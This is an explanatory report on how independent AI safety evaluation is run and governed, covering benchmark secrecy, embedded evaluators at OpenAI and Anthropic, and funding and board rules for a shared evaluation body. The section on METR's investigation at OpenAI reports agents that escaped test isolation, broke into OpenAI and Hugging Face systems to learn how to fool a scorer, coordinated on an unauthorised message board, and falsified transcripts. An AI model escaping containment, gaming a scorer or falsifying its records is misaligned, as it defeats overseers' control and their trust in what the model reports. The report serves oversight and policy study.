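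MLCommons randomly assigned prompts from the same pool to the practice and official sets, so a model should do about equally well on both. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 percent of the practice prompts and 3 percent of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. The most likely explanation would be that the developer had tuned the chatbot to the practice set.

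MLCommons also keeps its scoring system secret. Several AI models judge each answer, and MLCommons doesn't reveal exactly which models or how it combines their verdicts. A developer that had the scoring system could use it to filter out every answer that would lose marks, and get a perfect score with a product that was still unsafe in other ways.

insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts. This says less about the second test. Some models run on their developers' servers, which receive the official prompts during the first one. The benchmark's own list of possible failures includes the risk of sending prompts to developers in this way.

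The members' influence is easier to see in which systems are graded. Companies that sponsored the work could have their systems included in the first results. MLCommons also publishes an "Opt Out" list of systems that qualified for grading but whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results. A version of xAI's Grok 3 is on it. Publishing the list is better than omitting these systems without saying so, but readers can't tell whether a provider refused the test on principle or asked for the omission after a bad result. An evaluation body could fix this by recording the date of each refusal and whether testing had already begun.

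### When developers should see the questions

Keeping the questions secret makes faults harder to fix. A developer that learns only that its model gave 40 harmful answers can't tell what went wrong. Google would have had this problem in the encrypted test. Developers who see the questions can also spot faulty ones that the body's staff may have missed, such as a question whose official answer is wrong.

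According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run an online test on a practice set, scored by the same private system as the official test. They can use the results internally but cannot publish them under the MLCommons name.

Training on data similar to a test's questions can also raise a model's score more than it improves the model. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70 percent, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the data gave limited benefits on other tasks. Chatbot Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't prove that scores on Chatbot Arena itself would rise as much. Still, it shows that access to questions like those in a test can help a developer raise its score.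 The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, compared with 30 percent for 83 open-weight models combined.

How much to share should depend on what the test measures. If a test checks whether a chatbot refuses to help a stalker, everyone gains when developers use it to improve their models. But a developer could use a test of hacking ability to make a model better at hacking. Some readers of the FrontierMath post similarly complained that contributors who hoped to warn the world about rapid AI progress had instead given OpenAI a tool for speeding it up.

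After an official test, the body could give the developer a sample of the prompts that exposed each fault, retire those prompts, and use new ones to check the repair. If it disclosed 100 prompts after each of six tests a year, it would have to replace 600. This would cost $600,000 a year at $1,000 each, the top rate reportedly advertised for writing FrontierMath's research-level mathematics problems. Simple safety prompts should cost much less.

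To test a model's resistance to determined attackers, the body would need to own software that revises its attacks step by step, as well as a bank of fixed questions. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, a company called PRISM Eval used such software on a model, and the attacks' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps.

### Who may publish a result

The owner of the test questions does not necessarily control the results. Epoch could publish any company's FrontierMath score even though OpenAI owned the problems. At Chatbot Arena, the public writes the questions, yet companies have more control over which results are published.

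| | FrontierMath | Chatbot Arena | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Mathematicians hired by Epoch | The public | Three outside suppliers |
| Owner or main controller | OpenAI | The site's operators | MLCommons |
| What a tested developer can see | OpenAI sees nearly everything | Conversations with its unreleased models | The practice set, and any official prompts sent to its servers |
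| Who decides whether to publish | Epoch | The operators, but a provider can withdraw an unreleased model | MLCommons, but a provider can ask for omission |

Under a policy adopted in September 2025, the site, then called LMArena, still sends the results for an unreleased model privately to its provider and lets the provider withdraw the model before the test is complete. This may be reasonable for a website that helps companies choose the most popular chatbot, but in a safety test it would let a company withdraw as soon as the result began to look bad.

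To prevent misleading claims, MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publicise only official results that MLCommons has published. A company also can't advertise a grade for a system whose weights, safety features or standing instructions have changed since the test. If a company breaks these rules, MLCommons can restrict its use of the benchmark's name, correct the record publicly or ban the system permanently.

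A jointly governed body would need to control publication, so that members cannot advertise private practice scores or veto official ones. Members can fairly ask for a few days to correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, but the body should make the final decision on what to publish. Some findings, such as a working method for attacking a hospital network, should stay private until someone has fixed the problem. The body could publish the score at once and the details later.

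### Transcripts, rivals and departing members

A transcript of a test contains the question as well as the answer, so publishing it makes the question unusable in future tests. Epoch AI publishes the full logs of most of its own tests, behind a check that blocks bots, which might collect the logs as training data. For FrontierMath, however, it publishes logs only for the ten problems that were already public. Outsiders can therefore check how Epoch runs the test, but not how it scored most of the answers.

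MLCommons's software keeps all the data from each test run in one store and the public reports in another. An evaluation body could use the same division to let its staff see the full transcripts, an outside reviewer inspect a random sample of them, and the public read the reports.

The output of a whole campaign would fit on a laptop, so storage costs are no reason to delete transcripts early. Security is a better reason, because an old archive might contain secret questions, dangerous answers and the output of unreleased models. METR's accidental exposure of unpublished evaluation data shows how easily such material can leak. A sensible rule might be to keep transcripts while anyone can still use the model and for a few years afterwards, and to move the older ones to machines with no internet connection. The member should not be able to order that transcripts be deleted, because it might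 do so just as someone began investigating an accident.

Members have good reason to keep transcripts and early scores from each other. A rival could train on the answers in a transcript, or use an early score to work out when a competing product will be ready. Competition law also restricts what rivals may tell each other. So each member should normally see only its own unpublished results, and a director employed by a member firm should see no more than that firm does.

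An urgent fault may justify an exception. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others, and their developers need to know quickly. The evaluators could first try it on every member's model. This would avoid some false alarms, because techniques that worked against one system in PRISM Eval's trial were often less effective against others. The evaluators could then describe the trick to the affected members without saying where they found it or sharing transcripts.

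If a member that owned part of the question bank, as OpenAI owns FrontierMath, left the body, it could refuse permission for new uses and leave the body unable to compare new models with old ones. The founding agreement should therefore give the body ownership of every question it commissions and a permanent right to use any question a member contributes. A departing member could take a copy of its own transcripts, with the secret questions removed, but the body would keep the originals and the right to publish findings from them.

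The member's employees would also leave with whatever they remember. An engineer who helped write the hacking tests could be preparing a competitor's model for those tests a month later. The body would need to record who had opened which questions, so that it could retire the ones departing employees had seen and know how many new ones to commission.

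## What has happened when outside evaluators worked inside AI companies?

Some evaluators work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, using what the company gives them instead of bringing their own questions, computers or archive. The industry calls this embedded evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside evaluators in during 2026, on quite different terms.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

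OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of the hacking ability of the company's models in July 2026. During these tests, the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Three outsiders then investigated the models' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who joined them under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and terms. On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as how the models had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for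 the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July.

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way reveals little about agents that did something else. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board the agents had used to talk to each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

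The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned from the extra records that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to the others.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been stuck on tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see from its own records that someone had broken in, but the evidence of why was in OpenAI's transcripts.

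The investigators also found that some agents had tampered with at least 96 of those transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the trick, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. An evaluation body that relies on transcripts would have this problem even if it owned complete copies, because the copies would include whatever the model falsified. The body would also want a network traffic log from a separate machine that the model can't reach.

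### What OpenAI kept from the investigators

The investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them it had shut down and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it kept outsiders from checking how the model behaved in similar situations. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

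The agreement excluded several important subjects. It did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had gone on since May, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. Shortly before the agreement, METR had set out what a thorough investigation needs (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts it wanted, but not the main model or the training data.

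METR took no payment but, in line with its policy on credits, used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators needed AI help to get through the material. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, one person reading without a break would need about 37 years. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which would cut a single pass through transcripts of that length from almost three hours to 16 minutes.

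GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5 percent of the attacking agents, did most of this reading. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed if it were. An evaluation body with its own processors could check a sample of such summaries with an open model from another developer. The company would have to let the transcripts leave its premises or let the body bring the open model in.

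OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a broad description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR could state whether the cuts mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

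OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. The investigators knew while editing that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and METR admits that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but they were in the position that economic theorists warn about, where an evaluator will need the developer's goodwill again.

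METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. But a commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and thought the law should perhaps require this after serious incidents.

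### Anthropic hires a business partner

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so they could verify safety commitments. Six days later Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. Faculty, an AI company Accenture had acquired, would lead the work, which includes testing the models' safeguards and trying to make the models misbehave.

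Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so it is unclear how much will pay for evaluators at Anthropic.

Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint group to help companies adopt its Claude models, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture employees. A report that Claude was dangerous could therefore cost Accenture some sales. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it could probably afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fee, but the managers of the joint group would still have a reason to hope for a mild report.

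Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It said it did so because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing a pilot in which METR would use its own funds. A shared evaluation body could pool members' money so that no single member could cut off an evaluator's pay over a report it disliked.

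Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should be embedded because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. It says some of this information would help attackers, and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can see the material in confidence and tell the public what they conclude from it. The statement also says evaluators need to be independent, which means they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

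### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

| The Forum's condition | Accenture at Anthropic, as announced in September |
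|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company | The firms run a joint business group |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic planned to add others |
| Public findings, with redactions only for narrow reasons | No standard yet for how evaluators report |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic pays directly |
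| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access "comparable to an employee's" |

The joint business group is the clearest conflict, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* drew attention to it. The difference over access could matter too, because the Forum wants evaluators to see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, whereas access "comparable to an employee's" could mean a junior employee's. Anthropic does better on the second condition. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers.

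The rule against other business would exclude many of the firms large enough to supply many evaluators, since consultancies often sell AI products. Some signatories have an interest in such a rule, including employees of METR and of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks. Both organisations do this kind of work for Anthropic, though the employees signed in a personal capacity. The rule is still reasonable, but a company that follows it will have fewer evaluators to choose from.

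Under the first condition, an embedded evaluator must not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies". The planned Standards Authority would not meet this condition, so by the Forum's standard its own staff could not be the evaluators. It could still set the terms on which evaluators enter its members' offices, and perhaps pay the evaluators.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still face doubts about its independence. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

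### METR moves into Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

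METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. The company can demand cuts only in narrow categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material was cut and whether it thinks the cut was justified. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI, where the company could remove almost anything that wasn't already public.

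Anthropic has created three levels of outside evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. In October, only METR was at the top level. A month earlier, Anthropic had promised Accenture the same access as an employee, but by October Accenture presumably had less access than METR.

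Anthropic compares this arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks, but the group is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and would treat their findings as results from a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both views can be right, because six people can find real problems even if they can't vouch for everything they had no time to read.

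### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers, whom the Wall Street Journal named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, the Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation helping to analyse OpenAI's models. Nobody has publicly identified the organisation or the material.

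The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI said it fired the three employees because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three had recently posted about AI safety. Balesni had estimated the chance that AI kills everyone at above 10 percent, and Korbak had written that he disliked much of what OpenAI did but was glad to be allowed to say so.

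The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly.

OpenAI replied on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It was also finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, it said, and would announce details in the coming weeks.

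Outsiders can't tell which account is fairer, because the evidence is confidential. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, employees who don't know exactly what they may show an evaluator now have a strong reason to show less. The Forum's conditions call for candid conversations with staff and protect evaluators from retaliation, but they don't explicitly protect the employees. A shared body could require each member to give its staff a written list of what they may disclose to evaluators, and to name someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day.

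### The White House accord and its auditors

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

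The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. If a company designs a filter to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose both.

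CNA (2026) reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, with only the company's own rules to check against.

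Anthropic seems to be the only signatory that had publicly named its evaluators by the December meeting. It mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and listed SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators too. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's contracts were still unfinished in October, and CNA's report of the December meeting names no auditor for any company.

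### What only insiders could see

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a separate project that began before the embedded programme. It saw test scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and interviewed researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

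The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. Internal data on unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. METR's estimate of the new pace remains rough, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic had also published its own estimates, which were not much lower, so part of METR's contribution was to confirm them from outside.

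METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. The cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

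Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the material is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was measuring. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the decision to redact. A second evaluator with the same access could review the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions, without giving rivals anything to copy.

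| Arrangement | What evaluators could use | What the company could cut from the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and staff interviews | Any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, and staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that cuts had occurred |
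| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Tools close to those of the company's own risk assessors | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Access like an employee's, as promised | Still unsettled in September |

In all four cases the company owns the models, the computers and the original records, and chose to let the evaluators in. None of the announced terms allows an evaluator to order a fix or delay a release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the Forum's letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

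## What rules keep members from controlling the findings?

OpenAI and Anthropic could influence the evaluators they let in mainly by deciding what those evaluators saw and published. Members of a shared body would have more ways to influence it, because they would also help choose its directors, pay its bills and lend it engineers, and any of them could leave. Separation means rules that stop a member from using these powers to shape findings about its own models.

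*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes detailed rules to keep members from controlling the findings. It assumes that Congress would make membership compulsory and that a government agency would supervise the body and approve its rules. The planned Standards Authority has no such law or supervisor. Its founders could still write most of Thomas's rules into a contract, but they could later vote to change it. Any change to the rules on independence should therefore need the consent of most of the independent directors.

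### Who sits on the board

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. He takes this from FINRA, whose board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. At FINRA, an independent governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one.

A majority of two is thin if the industry governors vote together. If two public governors join them, they win 12 to 10, and if one does, the vote is tied, which normally defeats a motion. If each public governor independently has a 10 percent chance of siding with the industry on a given question, the industry side wins about 34 percent of votes and gets at least a tie in 72 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because governors persuade each other, but they are a good reason not to let the board vote on individual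 findings.

Nguyen and colleagues report a related worry about FINRA, called "composition drift", that the public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and the board gradually pays less attention to the public's priorities. For example, a governor might join the board of a cloud company's largest customer or start hoping for a job at a developer.

FINRA's definition of independence would also be hard to apply in AI, because almost every large organisation buys something from Google. An AI body would need a more exact rule. It could exclude anyone who gets more than a small, stated percentage of their income from a member, and anyone who owns shares in one.

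Thomas would protect governors from retaliation by giving them staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. This partly answers the objection that members who can dismiss a body's board in effect own its assets.

Thomas proposes that member companies elect the industry governors together, so that no governor represents a single firm. He expects elected governors to be less able to push through rules that favour one company, and thinks a seat for every firm would make the board too large. But with only three members, any two could agree on every candidate and shut out the third. He accepts that each founder may need its own seat until membership reaches a set number, and the Authority would probably start that way.

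His method for choosing independent governors has a more serious weakness. To find people the industry respects, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. But if each of the three founders had one seat, two of them could block anyone with a reputation for toughness, and after a few rounds of appointments the board could be much milder. Letting the independent governors fill a seat alone after the industry had rejected, say, two candidates would partly fix this.

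Thomas also wants the government supervisor to decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members would be tempted to set the threshold in their own favour. The Authority intends to set that threshold itself.

### What payment by the reviewed company did to credit ratings

A company or bank that sells bonds usually pays a rating agency to judge how likely the bonds are to be repaid. Nguyen and colleagues call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators, and blame it for a loss of public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

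That figure doesn't prove payment was the cause, since most people in finance also misjudged the housing market. The 1970s provide better evidence, because Moody's began charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors were still paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to inflate ratings was greatest.

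An issuer can also take its business to another agency, which gives each agency a reason to be lenient. A shared AI body would face less of this pressure if every member had to use it, because a harsh report would not lose it a customer. The analogy fits the White House accord better, since each company there chooses its own auditor. But members of a shared body could together cut its budget, and they might all prefer easier tests.

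An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors can report more truthfully when the firm they review doesn't pay them directly. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories then polluted less. But the experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pool alone. Measuring a chimney's smoke a second time is also easier than repeating most investigations of an AI model.

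### Dues, a pooled fund and a levy on computing

Equal dues are the simplest way to fund a shared body. With three members, each would supply a third of the money and could threaten to withhold it. A cash reserve equal to one year's spending would weaken that threat, because it could replace one member's dues for three years.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pool much like the one in Gujarat. Each leading company would pay in about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The fund would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of the Enron scandal, in which Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the company it was auditing and ignored signs of fraud.

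Capital spending is a questionable basis for the fee, because a company that builds data centres, such as Google, would pay far more than one that rents the same computing power, even if their models were equally dangerous. Total spending on computing, whether bought or rented, would be fairer.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, and cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists set up that fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million for safety research. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes Meridian as the "independent administrator". Even then the separation wasn't total, because Meridian planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies,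 according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023).

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the money directly since then. So the companies' association replaced the outside administrator less than two years after the launch, and apparently nobody had to vote to weaken the fund's independence. This may have done little harm, because the fund gives research grants and doesn't judge its donors' models. The same change would be a serious problem for an evaluation body. The founding agreement should name a second administrator in advance, or let someone outside the industry choose one if the first closes.

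Thomas prefers a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.05 percent on $200 billion of computing, for example, would raise $100 million a year. Foreign developers and companies running open models on American machines would also contribute, and no single developer could threaten to stop paying. Thomas would set upper and lower limits on the rate by law, so that the body couldn't grow without restraint and the industry couldn't cut its funding too far.

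The levy would need a law, however. If cloud companies paid it voluntarily, they could stop, and Google would be both a founder of the body and one of its largest collectors of money. The law would also have to count the computing that Google provides to itself, or Google would avoid the levy on its own models. At a rate of 0.05 percent, a hospital that spends $1 million renting processors to analyse scans would pay $500 towards testing models it may never use.

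### Separating the standards, the machines and the tests

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a well-chosen board can protect a body that does everything. They would divide the work between organisations with separate funding.

| Function | Who would pay | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only sources outside the AI industry | A standards group that no AI company funds |
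| Building and maintaining shared testing tools | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluating models | Not specified in detail | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND working with the Center for Democracy and Technology |

Under this plan, companies could invest large sums in testing tools without paying the people who decide which results count as dangerous. The Standards Authority's current plans would break the rule, because its founders want it to write standards and perhaps also run tests.

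Money from outside the industry may be hard to find. Governments have it, but also have their own reasons to influence the results. Much of the private money for AI safety comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Jaan Tallinn, for example, one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic backers, was an early investor in Anthropic. If "no dollar generated by an AI company" may pay for standards, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, someone would have to check where donors' fortunes came from.

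Companies that control the infrastructure can also influence results, even if they have no say in the standards or the evaluation. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt. If the shared software allows ten attempts instead of one, the chance of at least one success rises to 65 percent. An engineer who sets the default to one attempt, perhaps only to save money, can therefore determine whether the model appears to cross a danger threshold. A time limit or a faulty scoring program can have the same effect, and an evaluator who trusts the default may never notice.

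Industry funding is therefore safer for infrastructure than for standards only if the evaluators control the settings. They should be able to read the code, change any limit, and go back to an earlier version. The engineering body should publish every change to the scoring software before it takes effect. A member could still slow down work on a tool it disliked, so the evaluators would also need some money of their own to build tools they can't get from the shared collection.

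Thomas would split the work within one organisation, with technical staff writing the rules and designing the tests, and a separate enforcement staff examining the developers. This is easier to set up and lets the two groups learn from each other, but both would still depend on the same budget and board.

### Loaned engineers and future employers

Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a good AI engineer costs. A body that can't hire enough people at that price will want to borrow some from its members. He would allow these secondments only on the technical committees that draft rules, where current knowledge is most useful, and leave the other work to permanent staff. Nguyen and colleagues would have company engineers help build the shared tools. Both proposals keep borrowed engineers away from judgements about particular models. The engineers could still affect those judgements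 indirectly, because someone who helps write a rule may know exactly how their employer's next model could satisfy it.

Recusal, or stepping aside from a case because of a conflict of interest, is the usual remedy for permanent staff with ties to a member. Many good evaluators will have worked for a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Barring them only from testing their former employer isn't enough, because someone with Anthropic shares could also profit from a damaging report about OpenAI.

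Strict recusal rules could leave a small team short of evaluators. Suppose it has 20 evaluators, 4 from each of the three founding firms and 8 from elsewhere. If people step aside only from testing their former employer's models, 16 are available for each test. If anyone who holds shares in one of the three firms must step aside from testing all three firms' models, and all 12 former employees hold shares, only 8 are left. The body could require new staff to sell their shares as soon as the company's rules allow, and limit them to developing tests until then.

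The Authority's most senior people may have conflicts of interest. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If chosen, he would presumably have to leave that board or not advise on models from OpenAI or its rivals.

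Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to deal with than those from past ones. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it now, and Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who move to companies they once oversaw. A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a company for a set time after testing its models. Under a similar American law, an audit firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

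A one-year wait may be sensible for AI evaluators too, since it would usually outlast the model they tested. But a person who could earn $1 million at a developer might refuse to join a body that imposed one, unless it paid part of their salary during the wait. Courts in some states, notably California, also generally refuse to enforce clauses that stop people from taking a new job. Making the members promise not to hire the evaluators would be easier, but competition authorities are suspicious of no-hire agreements between employers. The safest version might restrict the work, as the accounting rule does, by requiring a developer that hired an evaluator to keep that person away from anything the body was testing for a year.

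Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors who work with a single company. This prevents them from becoming too friendly with the company, but the team loses what they have learned about its systems. Replacing a third of each team every year would keep some of that knowledge.

### What rivals may tell each other

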